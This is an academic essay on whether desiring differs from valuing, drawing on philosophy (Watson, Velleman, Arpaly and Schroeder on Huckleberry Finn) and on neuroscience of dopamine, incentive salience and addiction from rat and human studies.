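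Velleman's main argument is that "regarding something as good" is ambiguous. A person who believes that the window is open treats this as already so, while a person who wants it open treats it as something to be brought about. If regarding something as good only means treating it as something to be brought about, then anyone who desires something regards it as good, but this does not make the desire an evaluation. Velleman compares this to imagination. Someone who imagines that it is raining also treats it as so, in a sense, but he makes no judgment about the weather because he is not trying to get it right. Belief is different because people form and revise their beliefs in ways designed to track the truth. To be judgments of value, desires would have to track what is good in a similar way, and Velleman sees no reason to think that they do. In his view, they must track only what the person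 could still bring about, so someone can wish for what he knows to be impossible but cannot desire it.

Tenenbaum can agree that a desire is not a judgment, since on his account it is only an appearance. But Velleman's argument still raises a difficulty. An illusion is a mistake only if vision is supposed to show how things are, and likewise the squash player's desire can be a mistake only if desires are supposed to show what is good. Cases like the third cup of coffee support this assumption to some extent, since many desires fade when people learn that their objects are bad. Urges like the squash player's count against it. It seems most plausible that some desires respond to apparent value and others, perhaps including some appetites and sudden impulses, mostly do not.

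Defenders of the guise of the good can always protect it by counting whatever attracts a person as something he sees as good. On this reading, to say that the blow appears good to the squash player is just to say that it attracts him. Watson never denied that it does, so the disagreement would be verbal. To disagree with Watson in substance, defenders have to claim that the player's desire contains something like an evaluation, which could be correct or incorrect. The case for that claim is much weaker for impulses than for considered wants.

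If the appearance view is right even about impulses, most of Watson's distinction still holds, though in different terms. The unwilling addict's craving makes the drug appear good, but he judges that it is not. Valuing still requires more than desiring, because the person must also accept the appearance. Watson would have to give up only the claim that appetites move people without presenting anything as good. Gregory's view would require a larger change to the distinction. The addict would have two conflicting beliefs about what he has reason to do, and it would be unclear why one should represent his standpoint any more than the other. Watson raised the same question about Frankfurt's second-order volitions.

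### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

People are right to discount an optical illusion, but when they discount a desire, their judgment is sometimes mistaken. In Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that by helping Jim he is stealing from an old woman who never did him any harm. *Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014) quotes a passage in which his conscience makes him feel "wicked and low-down and ornery." Yet when men come looking for runaways, he protects Jim by leading them to think the man on his raft is his father, sick with smallpox.

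Bennett began the philosophical discussion of Huck's case in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, where he treated it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. *Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder 1999) calls it inverse akrasia. Like an ordinary weak-willed person, Huck acts against his own judgment, but what he does is right. He also seems to do it for the right reason. Rudy-Hiller says in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* that Huck helps Jim because Jim is a human being just like him. Most readers think Huck deserves credit.

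Watson's theory has trouble explaining why. If Huck's valuational system consists of his judgments about what he should do, then he acts against his values by protecting Jim, just as the kleptomaniac does by stealing. Frankfurt's theory probably has a similar result, since Huck reproaches himself for his weakness and may well wish that his conscience would win. Both theories would treat one of the best things Huck does as something he was moved to do in spite of himself.

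Arpaly and Schroeder reject the idea that one part of the mind, such as reason or a set of higher-order volitions, is the real self. On their "whole self" view, an action expresses a person to the extent that the motives behind it are integrated with the rest of his personality. Motives, whether rational or appetitive, are well integrated if they are deep and do not conflict with his other deep beliefs and desires. The more integrated the morally relevant motives are, the more praise or blame the person deserves.

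Integration comes in degrees, so the view can distinguish cases that Watson's theory treats alike. The kleptomaniac's urge may be strong, but it has little to do with his other desires and conflicts with many of them. The surfer's love of surfing fits with his friendships, his plans and his idea of a good day. Huck's concern for Jim probably falls between the two. It draws on months of friendship and on his general kindness, but it conflicts with a belief about property that he has held all his life. If he had never held that belief, the same action would have expressed him more fully.

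### Does Huck value Jim's freedom?

One reply on Watson's behalf is that Huck has values he cannot put into words. He grew up among people who regard slavery as normal, and Watson classed attitudes that rest only on upbringing with the appetites. Perhaps Huck's guilt is like that of the woman who does not judge that she ought to stay near her family. Street's test also supports this reply, because Huck makes other judgments about what he owes to friends, and his verdict that he should turn Jim in might not survive scrutiny in light of them.

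This may be true of Twain's character, but it does not help with a boy who sincerely thinks that helping Jim is wrong and would say so in a cool moment, as Watson's test requires. Watson could instead say that Huck's real values are those shown in how he treats Jim. But then values would no longer depend on what a person is prepared to defend, and the theory would be close to Arpaly and Schroeder's.

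Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw from it, especially given the final chapters, in which Jim is a prisoner on a farm and Tom Sawyer turns his rescue into a long and uncomfortable game. Huck objects to some of Tom's ideas but goes along with them. His compliance is awkward for the whole-self view, which depends on how deep his concern for Jim goes. It does not affect the philosophical point, because we can imagine a boy who is more constant than Huck and just as wrong about what he ought to do.

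### Credit without ownership

Even if Huck deserves credit, it may not follow that his action expresses his real self. Rudy-Hiller reverses the story by imagining a boy with the same deep concern for Jim who overcomes his reluctance, obeys his conscience and turns Jim in. The boy seems blameworthy, although he has acted against what he cares about most. Rudy-Hiller's second example is a young admirer of Ayn Rand who praises selfishness but is habitually generous. One day she notices the inconsistency, musters her willpower and scornfully refuses to volunteer for a charity. She too seems blameworthy, although her refusal was out of character.

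Rudy-Hiller rejects the objection that these people must have cared a little about property or selfishness to act as they did, because a norm can move someone who does not care about it. For example, a person who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realize that the rules mean nothing to her. Besides, critics who infer some care from every action could also say that the unwilling addict takes the drug because he cares about pleasure.

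These examples are a serious problem for any view on which people are responsible *only* for what expresses their real selves. They are less of a problem for the whole-self view, which makes responsibility a matter of degree. It implies that the boy who turns Jim in against his own deepest concerns is less blameworthy than one who does it gladly, and that seems right. Still, Rudy-Hiller gives Frankfurt and Watson a defense. If a person can deserve credit for an action that is not fully his own, they can praise Huck without conceding that his action was fully his.

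Intuitions about who someone really is may also be unreliable. An essay from Oxford University Press (2015) discusses a study by Newman, Knobe and Bloom in which people's own moral views seemed to determine whether they thought a man's feelings revealed who he was deep down. So readers may see Huck's sympathy as the real Huck because they approve of it. A boy raised by abolitionists might sincerely believe that Jim should be free, but have a deep contempt for Black people and give Jim up because of it. Anyone who thinks Huck's sympathy is the real Huck because it is deeper than his principles should say the same about this boy's contempt. If that seems wrong, the intuition about Huck may depend more on the goodness of his motive than on its depth.

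Huck wants Jim to escape but judges that he should not, so wanting something and judging it worthwhile are different attitudes, whether or not Huck deserves credit for helping him. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, a desire is not alien to a person just because he rejects it. Some unendorsed wants are passing urges, like the mother's, while others influence much of what a person notices and does. A person's opinion of a desire is some evidence of which kind it is, but it can mislead, as when Huck takes his kindness to Jim for a weakness of character.

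## Incentive salience: the mechanism and the experiments

Philosophers often test an account of desire by asking what a person would say about his own wants. Rats cannot report their wants, but researchers can measure how hard a rat works for a food separately from how much it enjoys tasting it. The two measures usually agree, but when experimenters alter dopamine in the brain, the rat's effort often changes while its enjoyment stays the same.

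That result contradicts a theory that was once influential. Roy Wise proposed that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, because animals lose interest in these things when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. On this view, an animal without dopamine stops seeking sugar because it no longer enjoys it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine instead gives rewards and their cues a motivational pull, called incentive salience or "wanting". By then Wise had retracted his claim about pleasure, but the press still called dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical.

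### Measuring "wanting", liking and predicted value

Researchers measure liking by facial reactions to taste. On the day they are born, babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Apes, monkeys and rats have related reactions. A rat that tastes sugar sticks its tongue out rhythmically and licks its paws, and a rat that tastes bitter quinine gapes, shakes its head and rubs its chin. Berridge and Robinson ran a milliliter of liquid into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube over one minute, then counted these reactions on slow-motion video. The rat did not have to fetch or choose the liquid, so the count did not depend on its willingness to make an effort.

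In a normal rat, the faces seem to reflect an evaluation of the taste as well as its chemistry. A rat whose forebrain no longer connects to its brainstem still makes them, but unlike a normal rat, it cannot learn to gape at a sweet taste that has made it sick. The reactions also change with hunger. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, report that an opioid doubles or triples the positive reactions to sugar when injected into one spot of about a cubic millimeter in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain that receives dopamine. Almost everywhere else in the nucleus accumbens, the same injection makes rats eat more without making them like the taste more. These findings don't settle whether a rat consciously feels pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, treats liking as a process that can affect behavior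 with or without a conscious feeling.

"Wanting" shows up in what an animal does before it gets the reward. A cue with incentive salience draws the animal toward it. Some rats, for example, will sniff, nibble and bite a metal lever that has regularly appeared before food. The cue also makes the animal work harder for the absent reward, and the animal may work just to see or hear the cue. Berridge and colleagues give less weight to working for the cue, because a habit could sometimes produce that behavior without incentive salience.

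Predicted value is harder to isolate, because a cue that attracts an animal usually also predicts a reward. Differences between individual rats help. When the lever slides out of the wall, some rats go to it and others go to the tray where the food will arrive. With practice, both groups respond faster to the lever's appearance, so both have evidently learned what it predicts, yet it attracts only the first group. Researchers can also use the rewards an animal has already received to work out what it should expect, then change its bodily state and see whether its behavior changes before it can learn anything new.

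### Rats that like food but will not eat

Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine will starve with food in front of them, although they can still walk, chew and swallow. To find out whether such rats still like food, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and 10 others with a harmless solution. They fed the toxin-treated rats through a stomach tube and analyzed only the 12 that ate nothing on their own throughout the tests. Later measurements showed that eight of the 12 had lost more than 98 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a region involved in movement and motivation, and an average of 85 percent in the nucleus accumbens. Three of those eight had lost about 99 percent in both regions.

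The 12 rats made as many positive reactions to sugar as the controls. They reacted more to a strong solution than to a weak one, and they gaped at quinine as often as normal rats. The eight with the greatest losses in the neostriatum made more positive reactions to sugar than the controls, about 5.9 against 3.3. Diazepam, a sedative that makes normal rats like sweet tastes more, had the same effect on rats without dopamine.

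The researchers also tested whether the rats could learn to dislike a taste. They gave rats a new sweet drink and followed it each time with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three such pairings, rats with and without dopamine had both switched from mostly positive reactions to mostly negative ones. So the injured rats could still change how much they liked a taste based on what followed it, and their reactions were not just reflexes that the injury had spared.

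These results are strong evidence against the pleasure theory. They are weaker evidence that learning about rewards does not need dopamine, because the rats learned to dislike a drink, and Berridge and Robinson left open whether such rats could also learn to like something new. Only three rats had lost almost all their dopamine in both regions. All three gaped at the drink more after it had made them ill, but one also kept making positive reactions to it.

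Satoshi Ikemoto and Jaak Panksepp trained rats to run down an alley for sugar water, then injected drugs into their brains to interfere with dopamine. *A computational substrate for incentive salience*, by McClure, Daw and Montague, reports that the rats ran much more slowly but drank a normal amount when the experimenters carried them to the bottle. The rats' appetite for the sugar seemed intact. But they also moved around less before the run began, so the experiment does not clearly separate a loss of "wanting" from a general loss of energy.

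### More "wanting" without more liking

Experiments that increase "wanting" are less open to that worry. One of the oldest uses an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a deep brain region that helps control feeding. Rats eat avidly when the current is on. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that the current did not increase the rats' positive facial reactions to sweet tastes and, if anything, increased negative ones. This suggests that it doesn't work by making food taste better. Natural hunger, by contrast, increases both eating and liking.

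An experiment with amphetamine, which raises dopamine activity, shows more precisely what changes. Rats learn to press a lever for sugar and also learn to associate a cue with sugar. In the test, the lever no longer delivers sugar, and the cue appears for 30 seconds at a time. Rats normally press more while the cue is on. Berridge and colleagues report that injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens makes this increase much larger but has no such effect while the cue is off. The injection also doesn't increase the rats' liking for sugar.

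The timing of the extra presses counts against two other explanations. A rat would press more all the time if it were merely restless, or if it had come to remember the sugar as better than it was. The drug also could not have taught the rats that the sugar had improved, because they got none during the test. It seems to have strengthened the cue's effect at the moment the cue appeared.

*Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward* describes an effect similar to amphetamine's from a chemical that the brain releases under stress. Injected at the same sites in the same rats, it too increased pressing for sugar only while the cue was present. Dopamine is central to "wanting", but may not be the only way to increase it. According to *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016), large and robust brain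 systems produce "wanting", while smaller and more fragile ones produce liking. That may be why it is easier to increase "wanting" alone than liking alone.

### Salt and an appetite the rats had never felt

In the amphetamine experiment, a drug strengthened an existing attraction. Salt is a natural case of something repellent becoming attractive. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so they almost never experience the salt craving that a deficiency causes. Researchers can therefore teach a rat about salt in one bodily state and test it in another that is new to it.

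Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe such an experiment. Rats learned that one tone came before a squirt of salt water they disliked, about three times as salty as the sea. Another tone came before sugar water, and a third predicted neither. Electrodes recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. At first, only the sugar tone made these neurons fire rapidly. The researchers then gave the rats injections that depleted their sodium overnight, and the next day played the tones without giving them anything to taste. The neurons now fired at least as much to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, while their response to the other two tones did not increase.

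Related experiments used a taste as the cue and measured whether rats tried to get it, which neural firing alone does not show. Rats first drank a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt. Later, when they were short of sodium for the first time, they sought out and drank the sour or bitter liquid without salt, although they normally had no preference for it and had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

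The salt experiments separate "wanting" from learned value. The rats had only ever learned that the tone meant something nasty, but once they were deprived of salt, it became attractive before they had any experience to the contrary. The experiments do not separate "wanting" from liking, because salt deprivation increases both. Deprived rats make the faces for very salty water that they normally make for sugar.

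### "Wanting" as learned value

That result is a problem for the leading rival account, which McClure and colleagues published in 2003. They proposed that incentive salience just is expected future reward, as defined in a standard method of reinforcement learning called temporal-difference learning. In this method, later rewards count for less in the value *V* of a situation:

*V* = expected value of (*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …)

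Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away adds 0.81 to the value of the present situation.

To improve its estimate of *V*, the learner calculates a prediction error, δ, after each step:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

When things turn out better than expected, δ is positive and the learner raises its estimate for the situation it has just left; when they turn out worse, it lowers the estimate. Suppose a tone has a value of 0 and leads in one step to a situation worth 1. With γ at 0.9, the first error is 0.9. A learner that corrects half of each error raises the tone's value to 0.45, then to 0.675 on the next trial, and approaches 0.9 over further trials. Recordings from dopamine neurons fit this model well. The neurons fire more when a reward is better than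 expected and less when an expected reward fails to come.

McClure and colleagues gave the error a second job. When their simulated rat considers an action, it calculates the error that the action would bring and accepts the action with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(δ − *b*)))

where *m* sets how sharply the choice depends on δ, and *b* stands for a drug that blocks dopamine. Take *m* as 5 and δ as 0.5, to pick some round numbers. Without the drug, the rat accepts the action about 92 percent of the time. If *b* is 1, it does so about 8 percent of the time. The simulated rat keeps hesitating and takes much longer to reach the sugar, as the real rats did in Ikemoto and Panksepp's alley.

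The model also explains a puzzling effect of lower doses. Wise and colleagues gave rats a small amount of a dopamine blocker, and at first they ran for food as fast as ever. They slowed only over the course of a second day of testing a week later, much like rats that had stopped finding food at the end of the alley. McClure and colleagues explain that a weak dose barely affects the choice of action but makes each reward register as slightly disappointing, so the learned values gradually fall. The model has an advantage here over Berridge and Robinson's theory. They had suggested informally that each reward "reboosts" the salience of its cues, but it was unclear whether their theory predicted such a slow decline.

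McClure and colleagues' model does worse with salt. Suppose a rat has learned to value the salt tone at −1.3. On this model, that value can change only through new prediction errors, and the rat has not tasted salt since becoming sodium-deficient, so the tone should still repel it.

### The κ model

Zhang and colleagues keep the learned value but add a factor, κ (the Greek letter kappa), for the current state of the animal's body and brain. Hunger, a sodium deficiency or a drug can raise κ above 1, and having eaten enough can lower it below 1. The incentive salience of a cue is then

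κ-adjusted reward + γ*V*(next)

The adjustment usually multiplies the reward by κ, giving κ*r*. When something goes from bad to good or from good to bad, it instead adds the logarithm of κ, giving *r* + log κ. When κ is 1, log κ is 0, so both forms leave the reward unchanged and "wanting" equals learned value, as McClure and colleagues say. Zhang and colleagues hold that "wanting" and learned value match only while the animal is in much the same state as when it learned.

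In the salt tone example, the tone has a learned value of −1.3 and nothing follows the salt. In the rat's normal state, log κ is 0, so the tone's incentive salience is also −1.3 and the tone repels the rat. If losing sodium raises log κ to 2 (κ ≈ 7.4), the tone's incentive salience becomes −1.3 + 2 = 0.7, and the tone attracts the rat. The rat has relearned nothing, so the learned value is still −1.3. If the rat regains its sodium, log κ returns to 0 and the tone repels it again, also without any learning.

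Multiplying would give the wrong answer here, since −1.3 times 7.4 is about −9.6, which would make the tone far more repellent. A negative multiplier would make the value positive but would also reverse the order of the options. Suppose a rat has learned values of −0.3, −0.8 and −1.3 for three increasingly salty drinks. Multiplying by −1 makes the saltiest drink the most attractive. Adding 2 gives 1.7, 1.2 and 0.7, which makes all three attractive and keeps the least salty as the favorite. Zhang and colleagues think adding is more realistic, since the option an animal likes best often remains the least unpleasant when the whole group becomes unpleasant.

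κ is also specific to an appetite. A lack of sodium raises it for salt and the cues for salt but not for sugar, which fits the neurons' unchanged response to the sugar tone. This specificity tells against another proposal, that dopamine simply makes an animal do everything more vigorously. It is not perfect, however. Zhang and colleagues allow that a heightened state can sometimes spill over from one kind of reward to another.

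The researchers tested the multiplying form by giving rats two cues in a row, followed by sugar. The first cue carries the most new information, because everything after it is predictable. The second comes just before the sugar, so it should be more "wanted". The rats did poke their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second cue. Some of them had earlier received repeated large doses of amphetamine, which make dopamine systems overreactive for a long time (sensitization). A month later, the researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, with and without a fresh dose.

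The formula implies that a rise in κ should affect mainly the second cue, since κ applies to the current reward, not to the learned value of what comes later. If the sugar is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the reward counts as arriving with the second cue, the cues start at 0.9 and 1. Raising κ to 3 leaves the first at 0.9 and increases the second to 3. The recordings fit this pattern. Sensitization and fresh amphetamine each selectively increased the neurons' response to the second cue, and the two together increased it most. The salt experiment is cleaner evidence, however, because it gave the rats no opportunity to relearn, whereas here they had some because they were still getting sugar during the tests.

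The κ model does not determine how large κ will be in a given state, and modelers choose between multiplying and adding according to whether the value needs to change sign. The model is therefore better at describing results than at predicting their size. It does make definite predictions about their timing and specificity, and the results of the salt experiment match them.

A more elaborate learning theory might also explain the salt result. On such a theory, the rat remembers that the tone means salt, instead of only storing a value for the tone, and works out the value of salt afresh each time. Zhang and colleagues reply that theories of this kind usually require the animal to experience a reward's new value before acting on it. But a rat might not need that experience if it has an inborn tendency to treat salt as good when its body lacks sodium. So the experiment rules out the idea that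 "wanting" is a stored value which only new rewards can change, but not every theory on which "wanting" depends on what the animal knows.

### "Wanting what hurts"

Salt became pleasant to the deprived rats, and the amphetamine rats had always liked the sugar they were working for. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) produced an attraction to something painful. They used a virus to make neurons in the central amygdala sensitive to light, then switched them on with a laser through an implanted fiber. The amygdala helps give significance to both rewards and threats.

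In the first experiment, rats chose between sugar and cocaine, and the laser came on with only one of them. By the fourth day, they chose the reward paired with the laser 87 percent of the time. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to light, split their choices about evenly.

Other rats encountered a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire, and the laser came on whenever they were within two centimeters of it. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept away, often kicking bedding over it, as rats do with threats. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They jerked back from each shock as the controls did but returned within seconds or minutes, and most chewed the rod. When the researchers put a large block in the way, all five of the stimulated rats tested climbed over it, about five times each in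 15 minutes, while the controls crossed once or not at all.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment to find out which neurons were responsible. Stimulating only neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor worked as well as stimulating neurons of every type. Both groups took about 14 shocks per session, compared with about 2 for the controls. With a barrier in the way, rats with general stimulation made about 12 crossings per session that ended in a shock, rats with D1 stimulation about 10, and controls about 1. Stimulating neurons with the D2 type of receptor, or neurons that release the stress chemical from the sugar experiment, produced no attraction to the rod.

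On the fourth day the laser stayed off while the rod still gave shocks. The number of shocks fell to 3 in the general stimulation group and to about 2 in the D1 group. When the laser came back on the next day, the number rose again to between 11 and 12. So the attraction depended mostly on the state of the brain at that moment, and the rats had evidently learned that the rod was something to avoid.

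Some of the results suggest that the rats were not just putting up with the shocks to get the laser. As groups, they did work for the laser alone, touching a spout or poking a hole hundreds of times when this switched it on. But 11 of the 35 rats in this comparison never worked for it, and they still took about 14 shocks per session, against about 17 for the others. That difference could be chance, or a real effect that the test was too small to confirm. Nguyen and Berridge accept that the laser may have added to the attraction for some rats. They also point out that a rat could get the laser without a shock by sitting close to the rod and not touching it, but none did. A similar rod that triggered the laser but gave no shocks attracted the stimulated rats no more than it attracted controls.

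The stimulation probably did not attract the rats to the rod by dulling the pain, because they flinched and quickly began avoiding the rod once the laser was off. If pain relief were the explanation, the harmless rod should also have been at least as attractive as the one that shocked them, but it was less attractive. The shocks seem to have contributed to the attraction.

Warlow and colleagues suggest, in an idea that Nguyen and Berridge take up, that a thing becomes intensely "wanted" when the stimulation coincides with an event that already matters to the animal, whether pleasant or moderately unpleasant. This idea goes beyond the κ formulas. Multiplying a negative value would make the shock rod more repellent, and adding the same amount to both rods would leave the harmless one more attractive than the shock rod, unless κ applies only to things that the animal associates with some pleasure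 or pain. The stimulation also does not always attract, since Warlow and colleagues found that the same stimulation made rats more fearful of cues for shocks they could not control.

What the rats "wanted" is also uncertain. They worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod, and rats with D1 stimulation poked their noses into a hole about twice as often for that sound as for a familiar sound from their home cage. Nguyen and Berridge therefore suggest that the rod had become attractive as food cues do, and that the rats "wanted" the rod without "wanting" the shocks. The researchers stimulated the amygdala directly instead of changing dopamine. A protein that marks recently active cells showed greater activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the area that supplies it with dopamine, which suggests that the usual circuits for "wanting" took part but does not prove that they caused the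 attraction.

### Evidence from people

People can say how much they enjoy something, so researchers don't have to infer it from facial expressions. Holton and Berridge report in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013) that people whose dopamine is low because of drugs or Parkinson's disease still give sugar normal ratings for pleasantness. People with raised dopamine do not report more pleasure. Both findings agree with the results from rats.

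Evidence also comes from the treatment of Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. The usual medicines raise dopamine activity to compensate. Some patients begin to take the medicine compulsively, a condition called dopamine dysregulation, and some also start to gamble or pursue sex compulsively. Berridge and colleagues suggest that "wanting" may be spilling over from one reward to others, which would explain why a drug for a movement disorder can affect gambling. But compulsive gambling is not by itself evidence of "wanting" without liking, since the patients may enjoy it, and the medicines act on much more than the circuits for reward. The compulsions fit the ratings well, but a stronger test would measure how much the same patients enjoy gambling before and after the compulsion begins.

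Other studies separate motivation from conscious feeling. Berridge cites an experiment in which cocaine users worked for doses too weak to feel, and chose them over salt water. In another, researchers flashed happy, neutral or angry faces at thirsty volunteers, too briefly for them to notice. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those shown neutral faces, and were willing to pay more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect. The volunteers' ratings of their mood did not change, and the faces had no effect on people who were not thirsty. So motivation can change without a change in reported mood. It is less clear that liking for the drink stayed the same, because Berridge thinks the faces produced an unconscious emotional reaction.

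The main application to people is the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction, which Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge first published in 1993. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on* (2024), they restate its central claim that drugs can sensitize dopamine systems and so intensify "wanting" without increasing liking. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, sensitization is a lasting rise in κ for drugs and their cues. An addict could then correctly predict that a drug will bring little pleasure and still feel a powerful pull when he sees a pipe or an old dealer. Some crack users search the floor for white specks even though they know the specks are not cocaine.

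Former addicts are much more likely to take drugs than people who never used them, and a cue associated with their past use often sets off the relapse. Holton and Berridge use relapse to argue against three other explanations of addiction. If people took drugs mainly to avoid withdrawal, those who had got through it would have little reason to start again. If the trouble were ignorance, former addicts would be the least likely to take drugs, since they know what addiction is like. Habit also explains relapse poorly, because habits tend to take over when a person's mind is elsewhere, while an addict is in most danger when thinking about the drug.

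Holton and Berridge also concede much to critics who see addiction as a matter of choice. Most addicts recover by their mid-thirties, often with little help. Pilots and anesthesiologists who must pass random drug tests to keep their jobs are very good at quitting, and smokers on a plane wait until it lands. Holton and Berridge conclude that addictive desires are very hard to resist but seldom, if ever, irresistible, and that intense "wanting" only partly explains addiction.

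## Whether incentive salience is desire without valuing

The question of whether "wanting" is the kind of desire Watson described concerns people, because they can crave something and also say what they think of it. Holton and Berridge, a philosopher and a neuroscientist, believe that people with addictions often crave what they do not value. They describe addicts who relapse while regarding their drug as nasty, damaging and worthless in every respect. In a footnote they add that someone with this kind of want often does not judge its object worthwhile, and may not even know what he wants.

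### A desire for the drug itself

A desire is instrumental if a person wants something because he thinks it will bring him something else he wants, and intrinsic if he wants it for its own sake. Many explanations of addiction treat the desire for the drug as instrumental. According to one, the dopamine that a drug releases has the same effect as an unexpectedly large pleasure, so the addict comes to remember the drug as better than it was. He then takes it again because he overestimates the pleasure it will bring.

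Holton and Berridge think dopamine creates a desire for the drug directly. The addict need not believe that the drug will be pleasant or do him any good, so he can keep wanting it even after he learns that it won't.

Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, argue that everyone has desires of this kind. They contrast these desires with "cognitive desires", which depend on reasons. Someone may look forward to the new model of a favorite gadget, read that it is clunky and badly made, and stop wanting it without having to resist the desire. But someone who craves chocolate may still crave it after deciding that another piece would only make her feel sick.

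Beliefs about whether a drug is available, or whether one has just had it, affect craving. Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, cites a study in which smokers on long and short flights developed cravings only toward the end, when they believed they would soon be able to smoke. The cravings were about equally strong whatever the length of the flight. In another study, a nicotine cigarette satisfied smokers' cravings only if they believed it contained nicotine. Holton and Berridge's argument requires only that craving can persist whatever a person believes about the drug's pleasures and benefits.

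### Two signals

To explain how a desire could form without such beliefs, Holton and Berridge consider an animal that has to find out which foods are good for it. It could sample everything it encounters, every time, but that would be very inefficient. It could form beliefs about which foods are good and combine them with a general desire for what is good. Or it could adjust its desire for each food according to how good the samples are, without forming beliefs about which foods are good.

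This last design needs only a running average. If the animal has tried a food *n* times, with an average goodness of *M*, and the next sample has goodness *V*, the new average is

*M* + (*V* − *M*)/(*n* + 1)

If four strawberries have averaged 5 and the fifth is worth 10, the average rises by 1, to 6. Theories of learning use the same rule and treat the average as a prediction. In Holton and Berridge's model, the average sets the strength of a desire. One system works out the correction, here 1, and sends it as what they call the A-signal. Another system attaches the correction to whatever the animal is eating at the time, which creates a lasting disposition to want that food. When the animal later encounters the food, a B-signal turns the disposition into an active desire.

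Separate signals are useful because appetites change. Suppose a thirsty animal that has had plenty of sugar finds a sugary food that contains no water. It should keep looking for water, but it would benefit from wanting this food the next time it is short of sugar. The A-signal can form that lasting desire now, while the absence of a B-signal keeps the animal from stopping to eat.

Holton and Berridge identify the A-signal with dopamine, partly because of experiments on rats sensitized by earlier doses of amphetamine. After ten days without the drug, these rats still pressed a lever about twice as often as other rats when they heard a sound associated with sugar. Dopamine, while present, also seems to boost the B-signal. That would explain why one peanut at a party leads to many more, and why people who are full after a sandwich lunch will eat more pizza if they first taste a little of it.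 For the B-signal, Holton and Berridge suggest glutamate, a chemical that carries signals into the nucleus accumbens from several other regions, but they admit the evidence is far from overwhelming.

This design makes animals vulnerable to addictive drugs. The animal comes to want whatever it was consuming when its dopamine rose, whether or not that thing did it any good, and drugs raise dopamine by acting on the brain directly. Suppose a drug adds 1 to every A-signal. For an ordinary food of constant quality, the corrections fall to 0 once the desire matches the food's goodness, but the desire for the drug keeps growing with every dose, however little good the drug does the animal.

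The desire can also attach to things that merely accompany the reward. Pigeons will peck at a lit piece of plastic that has signaled food or water, using an eating peck for food and a drinking peck for water. Some smokers would rather puff on a cigarette without nicotine than receive nicotine through a vein.

Holton and Berridge disagree about why the rats sought salt when they first became deficient in it. Holton is tempted to say the rats formed a lasting desire for salt when they first tasted it, and the deficiency later triggered this desire. Berridge thinks that at first they only learned that the liquid was salty. If Berridge is right, "wanting" can draw on something very like knowledge of the world, even though it does not require a belief that the thing wanted is good.

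### Self-control

In most decisions, a person weighs desires against one another and then forms an intention. Holton and Berridge think that a craving largely skips the weighing and leads to action unless the person uses self-control to stop it. Dill and Holton add that self-control is a capacity in its own right, so what someone does depends on whether and how she uses it, as well as on which of her desires is strongest.

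One of Dill and Holton's arguments concerns people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. In a well-known test, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks give large rewards but carry even larger penalties, and the other two give small rewards that add up to more in the end. Healthy players prefer the risky decks at first but then switch to the safe ones, while these patients keep choosing the risky decks. The patients typically have normal intelligence and can accurately predict the consequences of actions. Dill and Holton conclude that the patients can still judge what is best but have trouble acting on it. The card game alone doesn't establish this, because a patient who was just slow to unlearn an early preference would play the same way.

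Dill and Holton's other main argument relies on ego depletion, the finding that people who exert self-control on one task do worse on the next. In 2014 they could describe this finding as widely accepted, but large replication attempts since then have found little or no effect.

The resulting theory matches much of what Watson said about independent sources of motivation. In the two-signal model, neither signal depends on a judgment of worth, so appetites could persist whatever a person judges to be good. Like Watson's cultivated appetites, a former addict's desire can lie dormant for years after he has renounced the drug. Since a craving can produce action without the person's approval, it can also move him to act against his values. Dill and Holton, like Watson, trace their view back to Plato.

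The match is weaker for values. Dill and Holton say that cognitive desires never move people automatically, and that acting on them always takes self-control. This seems too strong, because a man who thinks a letter is worth sending can usually just send it, and needs self-control only if something tempts him not to. Watson's view that values motivate people in their own right fits such cases better.

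### What rats cannot show

The rat experiments separate "wanting" from liking and from predicted value, but not from judged worth. If Watson is right that animals have no valuational system, the experiments could not make that last separation. On his view, a rat that keeps returning to an electrified rod desires it without valuing it, but the same is true of a hungry rat eating food.

This objection is correct about what the experiments establish by themselves. They still support Watson indirectly, because they reveal a source of desire that can operate in an animal that makes no judgments of worth. If people have the same mechanism, it would be surprising if the desires it produces always agreed with their judgments. Dill and Holton argue that the best explanation of craving and relapse in human addicts is that people do have it. But human judgment might have acquired some influence over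 the mechanism that experiments on rats could not reveal, so the argument needs evidence from people.

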